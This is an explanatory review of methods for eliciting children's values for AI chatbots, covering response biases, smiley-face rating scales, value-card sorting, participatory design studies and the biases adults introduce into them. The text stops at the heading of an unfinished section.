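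true share = (observed share − b/2) / (1 − b) = (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.60

This correction assumes that the children who follow the order would otherwise have the same preferences as the rest. That may be wrong if, for example, they are mostly the youngest.

Randomising also means that more children are needed, because order-driven votes add noise. With no order bias, about 100 children would be enough to distinguish a 60–40 preference from a tie with the usual 95% confidence. If 30% followed the order, about 200 would be needed. On the same simple model, the two-year-olds' 85% implies that order drove about 70% of their spoken answers. A 60–40 preference would then show up as 53–47, and detecting it would take about 1,100 two-year-olds.

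### Smiley faces

Researchers often ask children to rate things on a row of faces. The best-known version is the Smileyometer, which Janet Read and colleagues introduced in 2002. Its five faces are based on children's drawings and labelled from "Awful" to "Brilliant". Even the middle face smiles slightly, because children read a straight mouth as bored or irritated.

The main weakness is a ceiling effect, where ratings bunch at the top and leave no room to rate something better higher. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews more than twenty years of the tool's use ("UX" is user experience). In one early study, 47 children aged seven to nine and 26 aged 12 and 13 rated a set of online games. More than 40% of the younger children gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of the older ones. The younger group's average score was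 also higher, at 3.86 out of 5 against 3.49.

The review found 87 papers that had used the scale in some form. The scale's designers recommended that children give a rating both before and after an activity, to separate expectation from experience. In 54 of the papers, researchers used the standard scale only afterwards. A child who rates a chatbot "Brilliant" after ten minutes may have arrived in a good mood, and researchers couldn't tell this from a single rating.

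Read and Horton also report two new studies. In the first, three- and four-year-olds rated short learning sessions before and after taking part. Over four weeks, the researchers collected 117 interpretable pairs of ratings out of a possible 168. The share of pairs in which the child chose "Brilliant" both times rose from 14% in the first week to 40% in the fourth. Read and Horton conclude that children this young can use the scale with help and do tell experiences apart.

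The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Adults marked many of the sheets after a child pointed. One noted that a child who seemed to be really enjoying the activity chose "not very good", and another wondered whether children were just obeying an instruction to point at a face. A child pointing at random would also use the whole scale, so a spread of scores does not show that the scores mean anything.

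The second study is more convincing. Its 135 participants, aged eight to eleven, each rated three of four tabletop games. A game with a plastic shark that "bites" averaged 4.3 after play, while the others averaged between 3.5 and 3.7. These ratings matched what the researchers had seen in the room, and only four children gave top marks to everything. Order may have mattered, since the card game Top Trumps averaged 3.95 among children who played it first and 3.33 among those who played it third. But Bingo's average was slightly higher when it was played later, and children could see which games their classmates were enjoying. The scale seems able to identify a clear favourite among children from about age eight, but it is less certain that it could distinguish between two similar chatbots.

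Hall and her colleagues asked 71 children aged nine to eleven to try two versions of an educational game, one controlled with icons and the other with text menus. On eight questions answered with smiley faces, no child gave either version a negative rating, and the average scores were close. The children then put a gold star on a picture of the version they liked best. Of the 60 recorded stars, 55 went to the icon version. The children had a strong shared preference that the smiley-face ratings barely showed.

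In response, Hall and colleagues made the faces on the scale happier in stages. When the lowest face was slightly unhappy, none of 23 children used it, even for homework. When it was neutral, four of 26 used it, but only for homework. Finally, they made all five faces happy, from slightly to very, and called the scale the Five Degrees of Happiness. A group of 29 children used the whole scale, as did more than 130 children in a later evaluation.

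This solved the problem of children using only part of the scale, but it may not have made their answers more accurate. Hall and colleagues did not repeat the two-version comparison with the new faces, so nobody knows whether the ratings would have agreed with the stickers. Different classes also tested each version of the scale, on different parts of the game. Read and Horton object that removing the negative faces does not raise the top of the scale, and they point to a study of robots in which children did choose "Awful". Read helped to invent the older scale, but the objection is a good one. A developer would badly need to know if a child found a companion chatbot frightening, and the child could not report this on a scale made up entirely of smiles.

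### Preferences, values and pictures

The gold stars show that a simple format can reveal a firm preference, but they don't show what the children valued. Some may have liked the icons because they were easier to read, and others because they left more room to decide what to say.

Psychologists have tried to measure values more directly with the Picture-Based Value Survey for Children. Each drawing shows a character doing something that expresses a value, such as helping someone or being in charge, and the child sorts the drawings by how important those things are to them. The survey is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Values that are easy to pursue together sit side by side, and those that tend to conflict, such as caring for others and having power over them, sit on opposite sides.

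Researchers using the survey with primary-school children in several countries have found broadly this pattern. For instance, children who rank helping high tend to rank being in charge lower. This suggests that many children have an organised set of values before they can explain them in an interview. Sorting also avoids two of the biases above, since a child can't agree with everything or put every picture at the top.

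Some of the opposition between values in such a pattern comes from the sorting itself, which forces some values down whenever others go up. A pattern across hundreds of children also doesn't guarantee that one seven-year-old would sort the pictures the same way next week. And general values don't settle specific questions about AI. A child who puts helping first might want a tutor to give the answer straight away, or to keep explaining until the child can work it out alone.

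According to the OECD, children aged 10 and 12 give reasonably consistent answers across a set of six statements about such things as choice, learning and getting on with people. The statements seem to work similarly for boys and girls and at both ages, but not across countries, so children in different cultures may understand some of them differently. Recurring themes in open-ended research on what matters to children include feeling safe, being heard and having some control. A developer could draw on both approaches by making cards that show a chatbot keeping a secret, telling an unwelcome truth or fetching an adult, and asking children to sort them. The developer would first have to check that children understand the drawings as intended.

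### Fixes and how well they work

Randomising the order of options is the safest fix because it works whatever causes the bias, as long as enough people take part. Showing the options as pictures probably also helps toddlers, although the evidence comes from children who had already failed to answer aloud.

Asking children to choose between two things often works better than asking them to rate each one. Besides the gold stars, Read and Horton describe a study in which This or That, where preschoolers pick one of two products, outperformed the Smileyometer. They note that the two games in that study were very similar and that the children gave no ratings before playing. A choice also provides less information, since it doesn't show whether a child disliked both options or why they preferred one.

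Practice questions are sensible and easy to add. In one study with a robot, researchers first had children aged four to ten use the faces to rate ice cream, broccoli and stubbing a toe. If a child rates stubbing a toe as "Brilliant", the researcher knows before the real questions begin that something has gone wrong. Read and Horton recommend practice questions, but they cite no comparison of children who had practised with children who hadn't.

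Some researchers use warm-up questions to decide whose answers to keep. In one experiment in *Why Children Believe They Are Owned*, children aged four to seven first answered four questions about what people own. The correct answer was "yes" to some and "no" to others. The researchers excluded 21 children who gave the same answer to all four, and kept 62. Including the 21 didn't change the main pattern, but it did change the findings about age.

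Losing a quarter of the children may be acceptable in a psychology experiment, but in value elicitation it would remove many of the people the exercise was meant to include. Some of the 21 may also have understood the questions. Two of these were about a school and a neighbourhood, and a child who talks about "my school" might think that people own theirs.

Simpler wording helps, but livelier pictures may not add much. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Animated Scale*, tested a questionnaire about games with 62 children aged seven to fourteen. They replaced the usual disagree-to-agree scale with one made up mostly of degrees of agreement. They also asked positive and negative questions separately, such as whether a game let the child do interesting things and whether it let the child do boring things. Cartoon characters illustrated each answer by nodding and smiling, or by looking sad.

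Children's answers to related questions were acceptably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7. This statistic rises towards 1 as people answer related questions more alike. But a child who agrees with everything is also consistent, so yes-saying can produce a high alpha when all the questions are worded in the same direction. One item worded in the opposite direction fitted poorly with the rest, and the animations did not seem to help children with it. This is a problem because reversed questions are a standard way to detect yes-saying in adults. The study had no comparison group using still faces, so it can't show how much the animation contributed.

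There is better evidence for asking several short questions about the same thing. The OECD finds that this can make answers considerably more reliable than a single question, particularly at ages 10 to 12. It also recommends giving younger children fewer response options. Asking more questions takes longer, and young children's attention runs out, so a developer who wants both reliable answers and short sessions will have to ask about fewer topics.

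Help from an adult lets more children take part, but it can change their answers. Kooijmans, Langdon and Moonen report this effect in *Assisting children and youth with completing self-report instruments introduces bias* (2022). A recording of the questions would give every child the same help, but it wouldn't be neutral. Read and Horton cite a study in which women's voices seemed to make children less likely to give extremely positive ratings.

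For people with intellectual disabilities, photographs and other visual tools have reduced some of the difficulty of interviews. *The adaptation of self-report measures* (Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 studies of such changes. A developer who wants to include these adults could first replace "How often do you feel that the assistant respects your independence?" with a picture of one recent occasion and a question about whether the assistant should have done what it did. That wording still encourages a yes, so it would be better to add a second picture, of the assistant doing something else, and let the person point to one.

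## Participatory design with children: how it draws out values

Better scales and pictures can make children's answers more reliable, but an adult still writes the question and chooses the options. Participatory design, in which people help design a technology they will use, lets the child do part of that work. Researchers then infer what matters to the child from what the child makes and says about it. An eight-year-old who would struggle to answer a question about control over technology may still invent a bedroom light that nobody else can switch on.

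### From workplaces to children

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers worked with trade unions to give workers a say in the computer systems their employers were bringing in. They argued that people who have to live with a system have a right to shape it, and that workers know things about their jobs that designers don't.

Children joined participatory design in the late 1990s. In *Children as Design Partners*, Druin describes a team that started in 1998. Seven children aged seven to eleven met twice a week with researchers from computer science, education, art and robotics. *How Young Can Our Technology Design Partners Be?* (2002) covers the laboratory's first year with children aged four to six, for whom the researchers had to change their methods.

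Druin also defined four roles that children can play, which researchers still use. For a chatbot, they might look like this:

- A *user* works with a finished chatbot while adults watch.
- A *tester* tries a prototype, and adults use the child's reactions to improve it before release.
- An *informant* gives ideas and opinions at stages the adults choose, for example by commenting on early sketches.
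- A *design partner* belongs to the team throughout, and helps decide what the chatbot is for.

Testers can object to a value somebody else built in, such as constant cheerfulness, but unlike informants and design partners, they have little chance to propose a different one. In *Child–Computer Interaction*, Lehnert, Niess and colleagues reviewed 272 papers from 2005 to 2020 and found that adults more often approached the work as experts when children were users or testers.

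### Long partnerships and single sessions

In full participatory design, the same people work together for months and share decisions. The adults learn about children's lives, and the children learn what the technology can do. In the reduced kind, researchers run a single workshop, then take the drawings away and interpret them. Qi and Yu (2025), in *Participatory Design in Human-Computer Interaction*, found that some projects using the name lack core features of the method. Sim (2025), in *Provocation*, asks whether researchers just assume that designing for children requires participatory design.

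In the lightest form of participatory design, researchers ask children only for an idea. In *Participatory Design of AI with Children*, Bai, Judd and colleagues (2023) analysed 60 ideas for future AI that children aged 4 to 16 sent in to a conference challenge, mostly from schools and homes. One child proposed a robot dog that learns happy words from its owners and repeats them when they are sad. Another idea was to disguise job applicants' voices to hide their gender and ethnicity.

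About 27% of the ideas were meant to encourage kindness, but the challenge asked for technology to build "a compassionate world", so this figure mostly reflects the brief. The ideas also showed that few of the children understood how AI learns from data or how it might affect society more widely. A child who doesn't know that a chatbot can store conversations is unlikely to design one that forgets them. In a longer project, adults could explain this and then see whether the design changed.

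### A session from start to finish

*Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of a session on AI. Ten children aged 8 to 13 and nine adults from a design team at the University of Maryland each helped invent a "teachable machine", a system that its user trains by giving it examples. All the children had already trained a simple image-recognition program, and some had trained a second one at a museum.

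In the warm-up, the group sat in a circle and everyone said how they would help a friend who was making mistakes while learning something. This introduced, without technical language, the idea of training a machine. *Growing With the Condition* (2026) describes a much more elaborate warm-up, for a workshop on medical technology at a children's camp. The researchers invented a Kingdom of Cardia, where children became knights on a quest. The children first played a matching game about the heart, then designed solutions to the problems of a character called Lady Elira. The researchers used a story partly because children may find it easier to express difficult feelings through fiction than directly.

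Dwivedi and colleagues let each child choose a problem from their own life for the machine to address. Penny, an 11-year-old cheerleader (all names are pseudonyms), chose falls. Adrian, also 11, chose bullies and an annoying younger brother. These choices are already evidence of what matters to the children, and no adult had to suggest a topic.

The order of steps in a workshop may matter. In an American workshop on imagined robots, researchers used personal photographs to get 14 children talking about their everyday lives. The researchers mentioned robots only after the children had described their values and the challenges they faced. If the researchers had introduced robots first, the children might have started from robots they knew from films and looked for uses for them.

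Each child worked with an adult to draw a machine on a large storyboard. It had printed sections for what the machine takes in and puts out, what technology it uses, how it works in real life, how to train it, what mistakes it might make, and how it would recover. The adults asked follow-up questions, such as how the child would test the machine. Penny drew a bracelet that detects when a cheerleader is falling, tells everybody else to get off the mat, and then inflates it.

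**Presenting and grouping.** The children then explained their machines to the whole team while an adult wrote the main points on a whiteboard. This lets the team spot themes that several designs share, such as help with maths, and gives the children another chance to explain their reasons.

Afterwards, two researchers inferred values from the storyboards, recordings and field notes using the Rokeach Value Survey, a list of 36 values by the social psychologist Milton Rokeach. Half are "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving, such as obedience, and half are "terminal" values, or conditions people want to end up in, such as a comfortable life. The researchers coded the material separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They did not report how often they had disagreed, so it is hard to tell whether another pair would have found the same values.

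### What the inferred values are worth

Dwivedi and colleagues found capability, logic, helpfulness and responsibility in all ten designs. Obedience appeared in six, including those by all five eight-year-olds. Among the terminal values, a comfortable life appeared in seven designs and family security in three, while inner harmony and an exciting life appeared in one each.

The unanimous results are the least informative. Almost any machine worth inventing is capable and helpful. The researchers counted a design as valuing logic when the child explained its inputs, outputs or training, but every child had to explain these on the storyboard. They took responsibility to mean dependability, and inferred it partly from how the machine would recover from errors, which was also a section on the sheet.

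Obedience is more interesting because not every design had it, but it needs careful interpretation. Rokeach's instrumental values describe how people think they themselves should behave, whereas the researchers applied them to how children wanted machines to behave. A boy who wants a robot that comes when he calls may not much value obedience in people. What he wants from the robot is arguably more useful to an AI designer than what he values in people, but it shouldn't be mistaken for a description of his character.

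A developer would learn more from the details of the children's designs than from the value labels researchers gave them. Alan, who was 11, designed a wall device called Mr. Crab that would learn to recognise his emotions and call his mother when he was sad. He explained that he already does this himself: "when you're sad, I just call my mom". The researchers reasonably coded the design as inner harmony and family security, but those labels leave out that Alan wanted the device to notice he was unhappy and fetch a person, and did not ask it to comfort him itself.

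*Examining the Values Reflected by Children during AI Problem Formulation* (Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper by the same team, reports much the same values from five children (aged 7 to 13 in the abstract, but 8 to 13 in the main text). It uses the same pseudonyms for two of the children, describes the same bracelet and emotion detector, and shares a quotation with the later paper. The data therefore probably overlap, and the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

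The 14 children who imagined robots had partly different concerns. Their ideas fell into four groups: automating chores connected with hobbies, looking after the environment, improving education, and enforcing healthy habits with digital devices. The last group resembles the attitude of the Northern Irish teenagers who disapproved of AI but used it for convenience.

### Why making something can reveal more than a question

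A design has to do something in a particular situation, so making one can expose a conflict that an opinion question would miss. Adrian wanted a robot bodyguard with a mind of its own, so that he wouldn't have to keep telling it what to learn. As he explained this, he began to worry that a huge armed robot might turn against him. If someone had only asked him whether robots should think for themselves, he could have said yes without raising that worry.

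Making things also lets children go beyond the answers adults have listed for them. Ollie, aged eight, wanted her light to respond only to her own clap, and to recognise her face to make sure it was her. A researcher writing a questionnaire about smart lights would probably have asked about brightness, cost or ease of use.

A drawing stays on the table, so the child has less to remember and can point to parts of it. The adult can ask "What happens if it gets that wrong?", which is easier to answer than "Why is safety important to you?"

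These are good reasons to expect that making things helps, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Dwivedi and colleagues did not also give the children an ordinary interview, so we can't tell how much they would have said in one. The researchers say further studies are needed to show that storyboards work better than other techniques, such as sketching or building prototypes. The method also still depends on speech, since without Alan's explanation Mr. Crab would look like a video phone with a camera.

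### Putting the values on cards

Some researchers reduce the guesswork by naming values at the start. Caelenberghe, Lochrie and Read (2025) tried this in *UX Values Framing* with 65 children and teenagers aged 9 to 18. Their subject was how museums should treat objects acquired under colonial rule, but the procedure could be adapted to AI.

A session lasted about half an hour. Participants first heard an invented story in which Tutankhamun's mask had been taken illicitly, and chose one of four responses, ranging from saying nothing about its origins to returning it and displaying a copy. They then sorted 17 value cards and placed their top seven around a picture of a museum display. Each value had a matching transparent card with a statement on it, and participants laid these over the picture to show what visitors should see. Finally, they used cards for actions such as making a statement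 smaller or scribbling over it.

Each participant started with the previous person's board and reacted to their choices before sorting the values again. This brings out disagreement between children who never meet and shows how strong it is, since scribbling over a statement rejects it more strongly than shrinking it does. However, the first child's choices may influence the second's.

The researchers took 30 values from a museum association's guidance, cut them to 17, and checked the wording with primary-school teachers. Children in a pilot found all 17 overwhelming, so only seven went into the display. Cards like these show how a child ranks values that adults have already thought of. Any other values have to come up in conversation, so the researchers asked participants to think aloud.

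In *Children’s Design Values Manifestos* (Veldhuis, Antle and colleagues, 2025), 24 pupils aged 11 to 13 used a set of value cards as a starting point for design projects that ran for 18 sessions over six weeks. The researchers could follow how the pupils ranked and justified their values and how these shaped the final designs. In a single session, it is hard to tell a lasting value from a card that appealed to a child that day.

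### Children who design chatbots

In all the AI projects above, the machines existed only on paper. In two studies from autumn 2026, children built working chatbots, so they could find out whether they liked what they had asked for.

For *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues ran a two-week workshop with 76 children aged seven to nine at five American primary schools. Each child chose a familiar toy and described its job, its personality and what it should or shouldn't do. They then entered these details into ToyTalk, a program that turned the details into instructions for a language model. The children could talk to the toy by typing or speaking, and change its settings at any time.

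Of the 71 designs the researchers could analyse, 29 gave the toy a helping or caring job, such as cleaning up or assisting with homework. Children described 48 of the toys with warm words such as "kind" or "friendly", and seldom mentioned intelligence. In 41 designs the toy had to be civil, which meant no bad words, meanness or bullying, and in 27 it was not allowed to hurt anyone. According to the OECD's guide, most of these children would be too young for survey questions about what is worthwhile in life, but they could write rules of conduct for something they knew well.

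It is less clear whether the rules came from the children themselves. Teachers led the activity, and teachers also tell children "don't say bad words". The worksheets included banks of words to choose from, which may partly explain why the children's answers favoured kindness over intelligence. The results are good evidence that children of this age can apply familiar social rules to an AI, but weaker evidence that they care most about these rules.

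The children's conversations with the toys were less scripted. Xiao and colleagues classed 1,541 of the 2,539 messages from children as tests of the toy. A third of the tests were about who the toy was, including its friends, family and favourite food. Of the 68 children with conversation records, 24 also tested how the toy felt about them, with questions like "Do you like me?" Some told the toy a name or a favourite colour and checked later whether it remembered.

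In 58 episodes, the toy clearly departed from what a child expected. In 36 of these, it forgot or contradicted something about itself or the child, and the child corrected or reminded it 34 times. The children seem to have expected a toy to remain the same character from one conversation to the next, even though the design questions had not covered this. But the count doesn't show that they cared more about consistency than accuracy. ToyTalk ran on a small language model that received only the last 12 messages and a summary of earlier ones, so forgetting may have been its most common fault.

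The children changed the settings in only three of the 58 episodes. Usually they argued with the toy. A researcher who collected only the final settings would have missed most of their objections.

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, used a related program with 115 children and teenagers. The youngest 76 appear to be the children from the toy workshop. The others were 24 children aged 10 to 13 at a summer camp and 15 teenagers aged 14 to 18 in an online course. All could write rules for their chatbots and adjust four traits, including confidence (how certain a chatbot sounds) and transparency (how openly it explains its limits).

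On a scale from 1 to 3, the chatbots' average confidence was 2.68 in the youngest group, 2.62 in the middle group and 2.29 in the oldest. Average transparency rose with age, from 2.18 to 2.28 to 2.59. This might mean that younger children trust an AI that sounds sure of itself, while teenagers prefer one that is open about its limits. But the groups attended different programmes with different lessons, and Ozturk and colleagues treat the age differences as exploratory. The statistical tests also treated chatbots as independent even when the same child had built several, as in the middle group, where 24 children built 58. The results are therefore less certain than the tests suggest.

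In the middle group, 10 of the 34 chatbots that children built for hobbies or fun were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One child had built a chatbot that gave false answers and another about science, and called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. On a questionnaire, this child might have ticked "trustworthy", and a developer would have taken that to mean accurate. The researchers could see that the child meant something different because they could compare the child's answer with what the child had built.

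The program also limited what children could express. Ozturk and colleagues point out that it had no setting for a child who thought trust depended on privacy. The chatbots also didn't reliably behave as designed. An AI judge graded 1,568 messages from 61 chatbots made by the two older groups, and found that only 45% adequately served the purpose the child had written down. If a child's chatbot is rude, the child may have wanted it that way, or the model may have failed to follow the instructions. The history of changes to the design helps to show which. The older groups revised their written rules more than any other part of the design, and one child added an instruction to double-check information after the chatbot had started making things up.

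### What each method produces

These projects give a developer something very different from preference data.

| | Participatory design | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 children in the storyboard study, 76 in the toy study | 1,500 adults in PRISM, 3,603 in Community Alignment |
| Options | Children invent them, within a task set by adults | A language model writes them |
| Record | Designs, conversations, reasons and the situations children had in mind | Choices or scores, sometimes with a short written reason |
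| Main use | Finding concerns and ideas that developers had missed | Estimating how many participants prefer an answer, and training a model |
| Main gap | How common a view is | What people would have wanted if it had been on offer |

Small groups are better at discovering views than at measuring them. Suppose that one child in ten has a particular worry about chatbots. If researchers pick ten children at random, the chance that at least one of them has it is:

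1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

So even a group of ten children has a 65% chance of including someone with the worry, and a group of 76 almost certainly will. The child still has to express it, and a good session helps them do so.

Measuring how common a view is takes far more people. Six of the ten storyboards reflected obedience, but even if those ten children had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all children would run from about 26% to 88%. They were not a random sample, because their families had signed them up for a university design team. A developer also cannot fit a Bradley–Terry model to the ten storyboards, because they contain no repeated comparisons between answers.

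Preference data has the opposite weakness, because it covers only the answers children are given to choose from. If a thousand children ranked four comforting replies and none included an offer to call a parent, the ranking could not show how many children, like Alan, would have wanted that.

Design sessions and surveys would therefore work better together. A developer could run sessions with a few small groups, turn the children's ideas into answers or picture cards, and ask a much larger and more varied group of children to choose between them. Neither chatbot study ran such a survey, so nobody knows how many other children would want a toy that remembers its own name or a chatbot that admits its limits. The survey could also come first. If it found children evenly split on whether a homework tutor should give the answer, a session with a dozen of them might reveal that half were thinking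 of a test the next morning and the other half of an ordinary worksheet.

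## Biases of participatory design with children

Design sessions can show what children value only if the concerns expressed in them are the children's own. Adults influence the result at every stage, usually without meaning to. They choose the participants, set the task, run the session, select which ideas to keep and interpret the children's drawings. Mistakes in choosing participants are the hardest to correct, because later analysis cannot recover the views of children who were not invited.

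### Who takes part

The review of 272 papers by Lehnert and colleagues gives the broadest picture of the children researchers work with, although it covers every method in child–computer interaction, not only participatory design. Researchers worked mainly with children aged 7 to 13. About 38% of the studies took place in schools and other educational institutions, and about 7% in children's homes. Three-quarters of the papers mentioned no disability or developmental difference among the children. Autism was the condition mentioned most often, in 7% of papers.

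Disabled children who take part often get less chance to propose anything. Researchers working with children with cerebral palsy relied more on indirect evidence, such as logs of what the children did on screen. In studies of children with Down syndrome, dyslexia or visual impairments, adults most often acted as experts who spoke for the whole group.

*Norm-critical Approaches, a Way Forward to Increase Participation for Marginalized Children* (Teleman, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 health studies that set out to involve children and young people in marginalised or vulnerable positions. All but one took place in high-income countries. Participants were about two years older on average in the studies that gave them the most influence. The review also cites earlier work suggesting that researchers tend to recruit proxies or the most articulate members of a group.

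Much of this bias comes from recruiting children who are easy to reach. Kidsteam, the long-running design team at the University of Maryland, finds new children through people it already knows, so many of them have ties to university staff or to each other, as McNally, Guha and colleagues report in *Children’s Perspectives on Ethical Issues Surrounding their Past Involvement*. A similar team in Seattle recruited through professional contacts and word of mouth, though it aimed for a mix of ethnicities and family incomes.

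In schools, teachers may choose which children take part. *Whose ‘voice’ is it anyway?* (Papadopoulou and Sidorenko, 2021) describes a project in a London primary school where children aged 10 and 11 ran their own research. It was not a design project, but the relationships between the adults and children were much the same. Some teachers offered to help pick the "right" children, and one warned that uncooperative pupils could put the study at risk. The researchers accepted all 12 volunteers, and some did disrupt the sessions. If the subject had been a homework chatbot, leaving out the uncooperative pupils might have excluded those most likely to object to it.

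Children can also drop out of the data later. In *Capturing and Considering Idea Development in School Pupils’ Design Activities*, Read, Fitton and Horton followed 31 pupils aged 13 and 14 through four weekly sessions on designing outdoor games. The school had chosen pupils who were interested in making games and free at the time. Two of the 13 groups did not hand in all four designs, so the researchers left them out and analysed the work of 26 pupils. Excluding incomplete sets made sense for a study of how ideas develop, but it would be a poor rule for a study of values, because pupils may stop handing in work when they dislike the task.

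### How adults set the task

In the first of those sessions, the researchers gave each pupil a set of stones and asked the pupils to invent a game to play with them. Five of the 11 groups invented games about stacking stones. The next week the researchers added a smartphone to the task and showed the pupils an electronic version of Monopoly, and the groups' ideas overlapped much less. Read and colleagues conclude that a broader task produces more varied ideas. That is plausible, though the pupils had also had a week's practice by then. A workshop on AI that opens with a chatbot on a tablet will probably produce ideas for chatbots, and it gives children no way to say that they would rather ask a person.

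Adults also narrow the task as they go along. *Examining Adult-Child Interactions in Participatory Design*, by Yip, Sobel and colleagues, analysed 36 sessions of the Seattle team, which included 13 children aged 7 to 11 over the year. In one session an adult asked three children whether they wanted to build on a model rocket or a model cinema. Simon (a pseudonym) said he didn't like either. The adult recovered well by asking how they could make something he did like, but by then another boy was collecting materials for a robot and a girl was making a magic wand. Researchers who want to know what children care about should record these departures from the task, even though a facilitator with 45 minutes of design time has to treat them as distractions.

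Adults' assumptions about what children know can also shape the task. One former Kidsteam member who had never watched the television channel Nickelodeon recalled sessions for it. Children who had grown up with the channel's characters took part more. Children who already use chatbots at home would have the same advantage in sessions about AI.

### Power between adults and children

McNally and colleagues asked former members of Kidsteam how they now saw the ethics of having taken part. Twelve answered a survey, and six of these also gave interviews. They were very positive, rating respect in their relationship with the adults at 4.72 out of 5. None of the interviewees thought that the adults running the sessions had limited their ideas. They were happy to have left the details of consent to their parents, and preferred credit to go to the team rather than to individuals.

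Three of the six interviewees remembered a project or technique they disliked and did not think they could have opted out. They explained that their parents would have had to collect them early, or that they put up with a dull day because the next one might be better. McNally and colleagues wonder whether these children fully understood that they could refuse. A developer who counts attendance as continuing assent could therefore miss children who want to stop but don't think they can.

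The positive answers also come from a group likely to remember the team fondly. About one in five of the 56 eligible former members replied, and those who had felt ignored as children had less reason to. Some were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and the researchers worked at the university that runs the team.

There is little evidence for the field as a whole. Of the 272 papers, 43% reported informed consent of any kind, and only 23% reported that the children themselves had agreed. Some researchers probably asked the children but did not report it. Since 2018 the main conference on design for children has required authors to describe how they selected participants and obtained consent.

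Giving up authority doesn't solve the problem. Papadopoulou and Sidorenko told the London children that they were there to support them, not to teach. Some worked hard, but others stayed in the playground or ran around imitating the researchers in squeaky voices, and the researchers ended up issuing warnings like teachers. Papadopoulou and Sidorenko draw on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who distinguishes the power to make decisions from the power to set the agenda and the power to shape what people think is possible or desirable. For example, children designing a chatbot may decide how it talks, after adults have set the agenda by deciding to make one.

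A Belgian project shows how easily an adult can produce agreement. Van Mechelen, Zaman and colleagues, in *Applying the CHECk tool to Participatory Design Sessions with Children*, worked with 49 children aged 9 and 10 on technology to prevent bullying. They asked what should happen if the children's ideas made money. A boy wanted to buy a PlayStation for the class, and a girl wanted to help children in other schools. The researchers then proposed spending the money on more research, and the children all shouted "Yes!" The researchers call this a consensus but acknowledge that they may have influenced it. The boy's and girl's own suggestions are better evidence of what those two children valued than the shout, which resembles the tendency to say yes to direct questions.

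### How children influence each other

Group agreement can hide disagreement even when the idea came from a child. In a later session of the Seattle team, a boy suggested invisible blocks for a game-making program. When an adult asked who would like them, every child raised a hand. Then a girl called out that it would be much easier if the characters could just jump. Counting hands alone would have missed her alternative.

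Some children stay quiet because they fear ridicule. One of the London children was anxious about presenting to the school because "they will all laugh at me". This makes small groups less good at finding concerns that adults had missed. A random group of ten has a 65% chance of including a child with a worry that one in ten share. But if such children mention it in front of the others only half the time, the chance that the researcher hears about it falls to:

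1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Some children do most of the work in a group, and so most of the talking. One London boy complained that he had done nearly all of his group's analysis while the other two played football. They replied that they had chosen the colours for the charts and thought of two questions. The finished project would therefore mostly reflect one child's view rather than the group's.

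Copying is harder to detect. When five groups invent games about stacking stones, they may have looked at the next table, or they may all have had the most obvious idea. Either way, the children's answers are not five independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Thirty children in a workshop may provide far less information than thirty children answering separately, because answers within a group can resemble each other. The effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of children, m is the size of each group, and ρ is how strongly answers within a group resemble each other, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With 30 children in groups of five and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the effective sample is 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 10. If each group adopts one child's view, ρ is 1 and the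 effective sample falls to six.

Asking children to work alone before sharing should help. In Belgium, researchers had each child draw at home a class they would definitely not want to be in, then used the drawings in the next session. A parent may have helped, but classmates could not laugh while the child was drawing.

### Which ideas adults keep

During a session on programming a robot, Simon proposed a "random button" that would sometimes help the user and sometimes mislead them. The adults asked how that could be useful to anybody. He defended it, and the group began to combine it with Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button. Yip and colleagues count this as a balanced exchange, because the adults took the boy seriously and both sides contributed. Such exchanges are good design practice, but they make values harder to trace. Simon wanted a robot that might mislead people for fun, but the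 combined idea may only surprise them.

When more children take part, adults have to discard most of the ideas they collect. In *How Ideas make it through to Designs* (Read, Fitton and colleagues, 2016), 120 teenagers worked in small groups to design an interactive water bottle. Four investigators then examined fifty of the designs through six "lenses": hydration, reuse, aesthetics, coolness, business and innovation. Each proposed a product based on what they had seen. These lenses suit a water bottle, but if a company sorted children's ideas for a chatbot by business value and innovation, a wish like Alan's, for a device that calls his mother when he is sad, might be discarded because a phone can already do that.

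Children notice when adults ignore their ideas if they see the next version of the design. One former Kidsteam member remembered shouting "You're evil!" at an outside partner who came back several times without using any of the team's suggestions. Children who attend a single workshop don't get the chance to see whether adults used their ideas.

### Who interprets the results

Teleman and colleagues cite three recent reviews that found that children usually help produce the data, while adults analyse it and present the results. Any analysis simplifies the data. In the study of outdoor games, three researchers agreed to record "stack stones" and "make a tower of stones" as the same idea, which was harmless. But recording both "it should call my mum" and "it should cheer me up" as "emotional support" would do harm, because the two wishes require different behaviour from a chatbot.

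The London project shows a clearer difference between the children's and the researchers' interpretations. When the researchers asked how to improve the project, the children broadly agreed that the adults should be stricter and punish those who misbehaved. They said the disruption had happened because the researchers were not their teachers. Following the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, Papadopoulou and Sidorenko suggest that the children were judging themselves through the eyes of adults, as an oppressed group would. They also read the mockery as an attempt to challenge the adults' agenda, although children called such behaviour "naughty" and "silly".

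The researchers may be right, since children in a school have learned what adults expect them to say about discipline. But the project was meant to let children speak for themselves, and the researchers explained away the one recommendation the children agreed on. The interpretation would matter to a developer because the children's advice, taken literally, favours a classroom assistant that enforces rules, while the researchers' reading favours one that gives pupils more control.

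Researchers can check their interpretation by asking the children whether it is right, which is called a member check. Since children may agree with whatever an adult proposes, it would be safer to show them two interpretations and ask which is closer to what they meant.

### Involvement that stops early

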